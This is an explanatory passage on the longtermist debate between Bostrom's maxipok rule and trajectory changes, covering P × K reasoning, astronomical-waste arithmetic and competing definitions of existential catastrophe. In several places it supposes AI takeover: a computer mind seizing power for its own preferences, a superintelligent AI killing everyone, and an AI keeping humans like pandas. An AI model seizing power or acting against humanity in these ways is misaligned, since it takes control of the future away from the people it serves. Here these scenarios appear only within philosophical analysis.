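# Maxipok and trajectory changes: survival versus the quality of the long-term future

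## Survival, future quality and expected value

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity's long-term future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how the future unfolds. Many writers use the term only for changes short of existential catastrophe, where humanity survives either way but with better or worse values, laws or rulers than it would otherwise have had.

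People have debated how to divide effort between survival and the quality of the long-term future since at least 2013, when the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued for trajectory changes and Bostrom replied. The debate sharpened in January 2026, when MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argued in *Beyond Existential Risk* that maxipok can lead people to choose badly. The two sides disagree about a good deal, but they use the same few ideas.

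### Parfit's three outcomes

The oldest of these ideas comes from a thought experiment about nuclear war. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly anyone would rank them in that order. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war that kills 99%, or the one between that war and the war that kills everyone. He believed most people would choose the first, and they would be right if only deaths matter, since it involves 99 times as many. Parfit thought the second difference was "very much greater".

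His reason is what the last 1% carry with them. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If people survive, everything that has happened so far may be a sliver of human history; if they do not, the sliver is all there will ever be. Parfit pictured the whole possible history as a single day, of which a fraction of a second has gone by. (Five thousand years out of a billion come to a little under half a second.)

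Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who measure the goodness of an outcome by the sum of happiness in it, would regret the happiness that never came about. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. For them, the loss would be the highest achievements of these kinds, which he expected to come in future centuries.

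The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. Bostrom, who quotes the passage at length, finds this reasonable. He argues that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. If they never rebuilt, the difference in value between the second and third outcomes would be much smaller. The second assumption is that the remaining billion years would be worth having. Parfit compares all of later history with none of it, and this comparison does not address how good that history would be. If the future were long and wretched, the third outcome could be the better one.

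### Expected value, impartiality and longtermism

People can choose their actions but not the exact results, which are uncertain. The usual way to compare actions is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then add the products. A rescue mission with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives, so on this measure it beats a mission that is certain to save 90.

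Expected value reasoning gives great weight to large possibilities, even unlikely ones. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) illustrate this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* with the number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be none only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a future ten thousand times as populous as first assumed multiplies it by about a hundred. They acknowledge that the treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and that their case may depend on it.

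Bostrom offers maxipok for occasions when people act out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", which rules out favouring one's own family, country or century. People can sometimes take this standpoint without always having to. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, says that his approach does not require consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its results. People may also have special obligations to those alive now, and may weigh these against what is best for the long run.

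If we take an impartial standpoint and the future could be very long, it takes little further argument to reach longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes the further claim that these effects matter most in today's most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill take the "far future" to begin at some surprisingly distant point, say a hundred years after the decision. Neither thesis favours survival over quality. Greaves and MacAskill consider both reducing the risk of premature extinction and influencing which of several lasting states a surviving civilization ends up in.

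### Whether more happy people make the world better

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its basic dispute is whether adding happy people makes the world better, or whether the world improves only when things go better for people who will exist anyway.

The value of survival depends heavily on whether the absence of future people makes an outcome worse, because most of the loss from extinction would be the lives of people who would then never be born. Parfit (2017) considered narrow principles on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On those principles, it would not be worse if there were no future people, since there would be nobody for whom it was worse, and everyone now alive could blamelessly choose to have no children and so end human history. Parfit thought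 the principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years.

Person-affecting views have some intuitive support. It seems wrong for a couple to have a child whose life would be wretched, but many would say that they have no moral duty to have a child whose life would be happy. In his 1984 book, Parfit judged that a narrow person-affecting principle best explains these judgements, because the wretched child would exist and have a complaint, while the happy child who is never born would not. But he rejected the principle because of cases like resource depletion. A society that depletes its resources lowers the quality of life of people centuries later, but it also changes who meets and therefore who is born. The later people would not have existed without the policy, so it is worse for none of them, yet there is surely something wrong with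 it.

Bostrom's simplified framework assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. The assumption about timing restates the impartial standpoint, while the one about existence is a disputed position in population ethics. A reader can accept either assumption without the other.

The value of quality depends less on the dispute. Someone who sees no gain in adding people can still prefer that whoever lives in the year 3000 lives well. But Depletion shows that acts which improve the far future usually change who lives in it, so a strict believer in the narrow principle loses the ordinary reason to improve good lives there, though they keep a reason to prevent lives that are bad for those who live them. And if a future is better partly because it contains more people, that part of its value depends on population ethics just as the value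 of survival does.

Survival could also be bad on balance. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks whether, and to what extent, humanity's continued existence is morally desirable. On the negative side, he points to our treatment of animals, which suggests that we may also mistreat any conscious machines we come to share the world with and regard mainly as tools.

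### The value of the future as P × K

MacAskill and Assadi describe the prospects of the future with two numbers. P is the probability that existential catastrophe does not happen. K is the expected value of the future on the condition that it does not happen, that is, the average over all the futures in which humanity comes through, with more weight on the likelier ones. Counting both branches, the expected value of the future is

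P × K + (1 − P) × (value of the future after a catastrophe).

Set the value after a catastrophe at zero and the second term disappears, leaving **P × K**.

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a technical companion to the MacAskill essays that the research organisation also published, derives the same product, writing S for surviving and F for flourishing. It sets a scale on which extinction is zero and a "best feasible future" is one. Forethought places that future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. Any future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero counts as a catastrophe. K = 0.50 therefore means that, if we avoid catastrophe, we should expect a future half as good as the best feasible one.

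The product is useful because it is crude, and it omits several things.

Forethought separates value before 2100 from value after it, and P × K covers only the later part. An extinction event would kill everyone alive at the time, which is a very strong reason to prevent it, but P × K leaves this out. MacAskill grants that obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival.

P covers catastrophe in this century, and Forethought also assumes that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries.

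The value of what follows a catastrophe is only roughly zero. An AI takeover that left 0.05% of the best feasible value would count as a catastrophe, while one that left 0.5% would count as survival with a very low K, though the two outcomes are similar. K also includes futures worse than extinction, with enormous suffering. If these carried enough weight, K would be negative and raising P would do harm. Forethought assumes that K is positive.

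If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. Bostrom called the first "very far from certain", and less likely still if the great apes died with us. But Forethought thinks nonhuman life on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization if only *Homo sapiens* disappeared, and puts the chance that aliens would fill the gap if no intelligent life from Earth did so at about even. These estimates are guesses, as Forethought says, but if they are anywhere near right, the loss from some human extinctions would be smaller than the full value of what humanity might have achieved.

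Finally, P and K may be linked, and ignoring the link can change the answer by a large factor. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the well-run state, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future, if we survive, is worth 19% of the best feasible one. In the badly run state, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the value 10%. If an intervention prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that we are in the badly run state rises from 50% to 95%, because most such catastrophes occur there. The expected value of the saved future then falls from 10% to 1.9%, so on these invented numbers, saving the world is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth. Forethought also gives an opposing argument: if AI turns out to need very little computing power, takeover is more likely,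 but the future we would save could also hold more value. It thinks the first argument is stronger but calls the matter debatable.

### One more point of each

If P = 0.80 and K = 0.50, the expected value of the future is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40% of the value of the best feasible future.

- One more percentage point of P makes it 0.81 × 0.50 = 0.405, a gain of 0.005.
- One more percentage point of K makes it 0.80 × 0.51 = 0.408, a gain of 0.008.

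Raising P by a percentage point adds value in proportion to K, and raising K by a point adds value in proportion to P, so a point of K is worth more whenever P is higher than K. In MacAskill's example, P is 80% and K is 10%, which makes a point of K eight times as valuable as a point of P. The reverse can hold when survival is unlikely. If P is 1% and K is 50%, a point of P adds 0.005 and a point of K adds 0.0001. A LessWrong post, *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely (I)*, considers a 99% chance of extinction. It accepts that MacAskill's argument would still apply if some intervention raised K a hundredfold, but argues that work on quality becomes different in kind when survival is unlikely, in ways that count against doing it.

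These comparisons assume equal gains and leave out how hard each gain is to achieve. If the money that buys one point of K would buy two points of P, then P is the better purchase, with a gain of 0.010 against 0.008. In this example, K is the better purchase only if a point of it costs less than 1.6 times as much as a point of P. Nobody has reliable estimates of these costs. Forethought itself says that if the case for working on quality fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort would bring.

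Some choices affect both the probability of survival and the value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from this source from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. Suppose the future without such a government is worth K if civilization survives, and ignore other risks. Refusing the government then has an expected value of 0.99K, and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95K. Accepting it is therefore worse in expectation, although someone who considered only the probability of survival would do so.

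The example is invented, and its verdict depends on the numbers chosen. If the loss of quality were half a percent, the government would be the better choice. Attending to P alone would also lead to the right choice if only a catastrophe could have a lasting effect on K, or if all surviving futures were so similar in value that K could hardly vary. It would be a good enough guide in practice if the best ways to raise P were so much cheaper than any way to raise K that the second term seldom mattered. Each of these conditions is a claim about the world or about value, and people who accept all the arithmetic disagree about each of them.

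## Bostrom's maxipok rule

Someone who follows maxipok tries to raise P in the product P × K and gives no weight to K. Bostrom named the rule in 2002, but he made his best-known argument for it a year later, in a paper about what is lost when technology develops slowly.

### Why risk matters more than delay

The energy of most stars goes unused. An advanced civilization could use it to support huge numbers of people, and *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives we lose for each second of delay.

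Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. On one estimate, a vast computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If computers could run minds like ours, the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ people at once. With lifespans of about a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century, or about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives.

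Bostrom also gives a biological estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could run a person. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose over 10¹³ potential lives. Bostrom cares mainly that the numbers are huge, and less about their exact values.

Bostrom thinks reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress, because we might never colonize space at all. He estimates that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. This holds even though few other causes seem able to match the 10¹³ lives that these figures imply for each second gained.

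Suppose that a space-faring civilization would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total. If colonization were otherwise certain, a 1% risk of never colonizing would lose the same amount in expectation. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the break-even delay is longer than ten million years. It is also longer if colonization is uncertain to begin with. If the chance of colonization were 80%, raising it to 81% would be worth a delay of about 12 million years for every billion years the civilization would last.

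The figure of 10²⁹ lives doesn't affect this calculation, because population size multiplies both losses equally. The result depends on how long the future could last compared with the delays we could cause, which Bostrom puts at years or decades. In a billion-year future, a ten-year delay is as bad as an existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

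The comparison assumes that the delay itself adds no risk. A civilization that waited ten million years on one planet would face any risks that arose in the meantime, so the comparison applies only to the net change in risk.

Bostrom says the argument also works on broader views of welfare, such as those that value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they do not count one person's welfare for less because many others exist or because it comes later. He thinks these conditions can be loosened somewhat if a significant part of what is good still adds up across people.

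### Lives worth living and people who already exist

The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that even current lives are typically worthwhile, and any civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimal conditions for good lives. But such a civilization might not provide them.

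Bostrom also considers utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who think extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new ones. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to benefit from colonizing space, a sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom considers this comparable to the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. Such a utilitarian should therefore treat existential risk as very important but not overriding, and should work wherever they can contribute most.

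The answer changes for a person-affecting utilitarian if some people alive today might live long enough to share in the benefits. Given how poor technological forecasts have been, Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of this below, say, 1%. The gain to those people could be billions of years of life, provided that extra years and greater mental powers do not quickly lose their value. This utilitarian would then have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but an equally strong reason to hurry, because medical breakthroughs cannot help people who have already died. A total utilitarian, who counts possible future people equally, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

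The person-affecting and total utilitarian views can lead to very different choices. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and asks when to launch AI far more capable than humans. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without it. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, then launching immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. When he adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. By Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic, a total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the same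 risk by one percentage point.

### Two versions of the rule

Bostrom (2002) first stated the rule in *Existential Risks* as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. In 2013, Bostrom changed "okay" to "OK" and "disaster" to "catastrophe". He also changed it from a rule of thumb for moral action to one for "impersonal moral action".

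Bostrom's reasons for the rule changed more than its wording. In 2002 he argued partly from the probability of existential disaster. He thought it would be misguided to put this below 25%, though he added that even about 1% would deserve very serious attention. In 2013 he relied mainly on how much a catastrophe would destroy.

The 2013 calculation begins with an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Reducing existential risk by that amount is then worth

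10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million, which is a hundred times a million.

Bostrom calls this the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space and minds that run on computers. Including both gives at least 10⁵² lives. He says that if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But his inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, so he understates the result by a factor of ten billion.

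Bostrom is more cautious about what this implies, writing that one "might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, including saving a billion lives for certain. He adds in a note that how to treat infinite values and extremely small probabilities remains unresolved. People who distrust expected value reasoning when probabilities are tiny can reject this conclusion and still think that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk matters enormously.

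The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He accepts the multiplication but thinks it is misleading to call the reduction small. To add a 10⁻⁸ chance that all 10¹⁶ lives are lived, we have to reduce the total risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires keeping the risk to about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%. We may be able to lower the risk in this century and a few after it, but we have much less influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

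Suppose existential risk is 20% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to survive about four more, and on Bostrom's assumptions about four billion people would live in them. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save about 40 future lives in expectation, compared with the hundred million in Bostrom's calculation.

The larger figure is correct only if the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect it once humanity reaches technological maturity in good order: no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone if we had many self-sustaining colonies, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help us foresee trouble. These reasons are plausible, but much of the astronomical value of preventing a catastrophe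 today depends on them.

### A rule of thumb

Bostrom says that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He means it as an aid to setting priorities, because he thinks altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats maxipok more strictly, as the claim that existential risk reduction should be the sole priority of people who care impartially about all times. Bostrom gave some grounds for this reading in 2003, when he wrote that standard utilitarians should focus all their efforts on safety.

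In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compares the rule to how a chess program chooses a move. The program cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position with a simple formula based on the pieces, their mobility and the king's safety. A high score does not guarantee a win, but it is a workable guide. People trying to do the most good also cannot calculate the effects of their actions over billions of years, so Bostrom suggests they use the probability of an OK outcome as their score. He says this measure rests on empirical assumptions and will not always give the right answer.

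He also distinguishes maxipok from maximin, which tells people to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. We can never rule out imminent extinction. For example, a change in the state of the vacuum that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment and destroy everything. The worst case for every action therefore includes imminent extinction, so maximin favors the action that benefits us most before the end. Bostrom says that maximin would have us all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok, the probabilities matter, so an action that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% is much better than partying, even though the worst case is the same.

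### What counts as OK

An OK outcome requires more than survival. Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe are extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and the later ruin of a good start. In one of his examples, machines without consciousness replace us. They might run a rich and capable civilization, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. In another, vast numbers of conscious minds exist but are far less happy than they could have been. A follower of maxipok should try to prevent these futures as well as extinction.

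Maxipok makes no distinctions among futures that are OK. In 2002 Bostrom called it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that sets a standard for what is good enough and treats everything that meets it alike. He does not say exactly where the standard lies, only that a flawed realization achieves a small part of the value that was possible. If the standard were 5% of the value of the best possible future, moving from 6% to 90% would count as no improvement, while moving from 4% to 6% would count as a complete success.

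Maxipok also ignores differences between outcomes that count as existential catastrophes. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom gave this as one of the ways the rule can go wrong. If there were a large risk of a "hell scenario", it might be worth accepting slightly more existential risk overall to make hell less likely. He also mentioned trajectory changes that are less than drastic.

Some of Bostrom's own reasoning supports caring about those smaller changes. In the 2013 paper, he observes that persistent inefficiencies add up to very large losses over an astronomically long future, so it might be worth accepting a temporary fall in welfare to secure "a slightly more efficient long-term realization" of humanity's potential. He uses this to explain why a flawed realization counts as a catastrophe even if everyone survives, but it applies equally to a small inefficiency that lasts forever in an otherwise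 OK future.

### Keeping options open

The best reason to ignore the differences among OK outcomes is that we may not know which of them are better. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone could agree on a wish, we would face a serious existential risk, because we might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was dismally flawed. Our present understanding of value may be confused, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures.

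If we don't yet know which futures are best, it is valuable to keep our options open and improve our ability to choose between them. Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state in which it has much better knowledge and judgement, a greater ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and values that have not been corrupted along the way. Coordination and technology would give people more options, better judgement would help them see where each option leads, and uncorrupted values would make them more likely to choose well. An existential catastrophe would prevent all of this, so on this argument we should first avoid catastrophe and leave the choice among good futures to people better placed to make it.

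This does not mean we should rush towards that state. Some technologies may be fatal to a civilization that discovers them before it has enough insight and coordination. Bostrom points out that we were lucky with the atomic bomb, which needs rare and expensive material. If almost anyone could have made one, civilization might not have lasted. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering would save fuel for a while, but the rocket would eventually crash, so it is better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

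The option-value argument has an advantage over the arithmetic, because people can accept it without believing in 10⁵² future lives or in utilitarianism. Bostrom also finds support for reducing existential risk in other moral views. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically limit it. Bostrom acknowledges that these views may give existential risk less priority than maxipok does.

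The argument also depends on our successors being wiser than we are and still free to choose. A civilization could avoid every existential catastrophe but become worse at moral reflection, or hand power to people with no interest in it. If such changes can last without amounting to an existential catastrophe, then keeping options open is a reason to prevent them too, but maxipok gives no weight to doing so.

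## How definitions of existential risk came to include curtailed potential

What maxipok recommends depends on which futures count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom has always included some in which people survive, so his rule is partly about the quality of the future. The extent to which it is about quality depends on which of these futures he and later writers include.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

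In 2002, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called the worst level of harm "terminal" and included in it permanent brain damage and a lifetime in prison, as well as death. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with terminal harm, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

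The word "permanently" excludes some terrible events. Bostrom says that neither a nuclear war between India and Pakistan nor a decade-long Nazi-style Reich, even a worldwide one, would be an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover.

He divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

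- A **bang** is the fairly sudden extinction of intelligent life from Earth, by accident or on purpose. For example, someone might release microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere.
- In a **crunch**, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of people whom technology has given far greater abilities and much longer lives. For example, civilization might collapse, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.
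- In a **shriek**, people reach some form of posthumanity, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". For example, a mind running on a computer might make itself vastly more intelligent, seize power and arrange the world to suit its own selfish preferences.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything we value. For example, those who spend some of their resources on play or other unproductive pursuits might lose out to competitors who spend everything on growth.

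Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, and wrote that crunches should not dominate our thinking unless progress slowed substantially. But he gave shrieks "substantial probability" and thought strategic planning should take them seriously. He also called the competitive whimper a weighty concern, because choices made soon might start a process that nobody could later stop. These were rough personal judgements, and he gave no separate figures for the four classes. Still, they show that he considered ruined futures a serious part of existential risk from the beginning.

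### The classes of 2013

In 2013, Bostrom kept extinction in the definition but changed the second half to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes it explicit that the loss is one of value, so a civilization could become enormously powerful and still lose its potential in this sense.

He also based the new classes on technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity means having close to the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature.

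**Human extinction** now means extinction before technological maturity. It no longer has to be sudden.

**Permanent stagnation** means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, level off (for example because a stable world government blocks new technology), or collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom finds repeated collapse hard to explain, because each collapse would have to destroy civilization everywhere without killing everyone, and collapses would have to keep happening despite people's attempts to learn from earlier ones.

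**Flawed realization** means that humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. It might never put its technology to good use, or it might do so at first but be bound to decline. In one of Bostrom's examples of decline, rival groups race to colonize space and waste its resources trying to beat each other.

**Subsequent ruination** means humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. He thinks all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition.

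The bangs, crunches and shrieks correspond roughly to the first three of these classes. Among the whimpers, harmful competition now counts as flawed realization, because the way humanity reached maturity made the decline unavoidable, while conquest by aliens counts as subsequent ruination.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so our descendants could evolve or redesign themselves into something quite different without humanity going extinct. He thinks such a change might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing it might itself be an existential catastrophe.

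This usage affects how to classify a superintelligent AI that kills everyone. In 2002 Bostrom listed it as a bang. But the AI would be intelligent and come from Earth, so on the 2013 definitions its takeover looks more like a flawed realization, and would be a catastrophe only if the AI achieved little of value afterwards. MacAskill and Assadi similarly write in *Beyond Existential Risk* that an AI takeover could kill all humans without ending the civilization they started. They also describe the reverse case, in which an AI that takes over creates a nearly worthless future but preserves our species, as we have preserved giant pandas.

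### Where values enter the definition

Bostrom explains both adverbs in "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw later, so a tyranny that people could overthrow would not qualify. "Dismally" means that humanity can achieve only a small part of the value it could have achieved, so a permanent flaw that removed only a little of that value would not qualify either.

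We can determine from facts alone, at least in principle, whether humanity has died out or stagnated. To identify a flawed realization or a subsequent ruination, we also have to judge how valuable a future is. Bostrom compares existential risk to concepts like democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but for some real governments we cannot decide whether they are democracies without judging what matters.

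Nearly everyone would agree that something had gone badly wrong if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology went unused. Other judgements of value are harder. Bostrom suggests that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilization that never did so might count as a flawed realization. In 2002 he also considered whether a desirable future has to include many of the people alive at the time. If it does, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a shriek, because almost all of those people would have died. He did not try to settle the question.

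Bostrom responds by treating uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. On his view, if we know exactly what will happen and reasonably think it might be terrible, we can call it an existential risk, even if it turns out to be fine. This widens the concept considerably. People with very different values can agree on every prediction and still disagree about how much existential risk we face.

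The definition also does not guarantee that an existential catastrophe is bad. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, although some would be fairly harmless according to some theories of value. He notes that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

### Ord's shorter wording

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. According to the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he also counts as part of humanity any new kinds of moral agents we might create.

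Ord classifies catastrophes by the kind of bad future humanity gets stuck in. Humanity could go extinct, survive without civilization after an unrecoverable collapse, or end up in an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

According to the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, Ord divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most or all of the inhabitants want a desired one. A desired dystopia might have no dissidents, so we could not recognize it by asking people whether they were content. We would need some independent view of what they were missing.

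Ord's wording is easier to remember than Bostrom's, but it omits "permanent" and "drastic". His discussion makes clear that he means permanent destruction. "Destruction" also suggests that nearly all the potential is lost, so omitting "drastic" matters less than it might seem. Neither author says how much potential must remain for a future not to count as an existential catastrophe.

### How much loss is drastic?

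Bostrom's wording for how much potential must be lost varies a good deal. The 2002 definition requires a drastic loss, but a shriek leaves only "an extremely narrow band" and a whimper only "a minuscule degree" of what we could have achieved. In 2013, a flawed realization leaves "a small part" of the possible value. Bostrom also says in the 2013 paper that it would be an existential success if humanity achieved "a reasonably large part" of its potential before dying out at the physical end of the universe. Many futures could fall between a small part and a reasonably large one.

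Bostrom considered one such case in an appendix to his 2002 paper, a far future with nearly perfect property rights. Those who devote some of their resources to things we value keep what they own, but their share of the total shrinks as more productive competitors expand. He says this may or may not be a whimper, depending on how much potential is lost.

The vagueness is awkward because Bostrom also argues that persistent inefficiencies matter, since their losses add up over an astronomically long future. He adds that a mature civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Efficiency in the far future therefore matters much more than output soon after maturity, and he wants humanity to eventually put most of those resources to "near-optimal use".

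Suppose that a future civilization permanently wastes a tenth of its resources. On Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, and if value is proportional to the number of lives, this is as bad as losing 10¹⁵ lives. That loss is enormous by his arithmetic, but the definition excludes it because a future that keeps nine tenths of its value would not be a flawed realization.

A special term for the worst outcomes still helps people concentrate on them, and it has little downside if few futures lie between the extremes. But in *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi reasonably ask why we should consider only drastic losses once we include catastrophes that do not involve human extinction.

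### Measured against what?

Even an exact percentage of potential lost would leave open what potential it is measured against. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) read Bostrom as comparing the future with the most optimistic potential we could reach. On this reading, missing an extremely good outcome is a catastrophe even if nothing happens. For example, if life could have arisen on some planet but never did, this would be an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to use "catastrophe" for events.

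They also describe two dictatorships that pose problems for other definitions. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and makes rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. Under a definition that counts only extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the loss happened when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition handles this case well.

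In the second case, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first. But if people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so on Bostrom's wording it seems there was no existential catastrophe.

They solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose that before the takeover, the future's expected value was 50% of the value of the best possible future. If a future under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance of escaping and regaining the old prospects, the takeover reduces the expected value from 50% to 0.5%. This is a loss of 99%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape.

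If the chance of escape disappears, the expected value falls from 0.5% to zero. This is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the remaining expected value. If people do escape, the expected value rises a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They think the origin of life on Earth was probably one. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", as a counterpart to existential risk.

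### Making expected value precise

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines this approach more closely. She first considers a simpler definition, on which an existential catastrophe is any event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Suppose you help someone cross the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children sets up a permanent dictatorship. On this definition, your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this result a little strange, though not clearly wrong. A definition based on expected value avoids it, because at the time, helping gave you no more reason to expect a dictatorship than not helping.

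Greaves shows that it matters how we use probabilities to calculate expected value. In one of her cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it. If they later discovered the truth, their expectations would collapse that day, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took power. She prefers to ask what difference an event would make through its effects. Discovering that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe.

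She also gives the threshold a mathematical form. Write V₀ for the expected value of the future before taking the event into account, Vᴄ for its expected value if the event happens, and Vₓ for its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

V₀ − Vᴄ > α × (V₀ − Vₓ).

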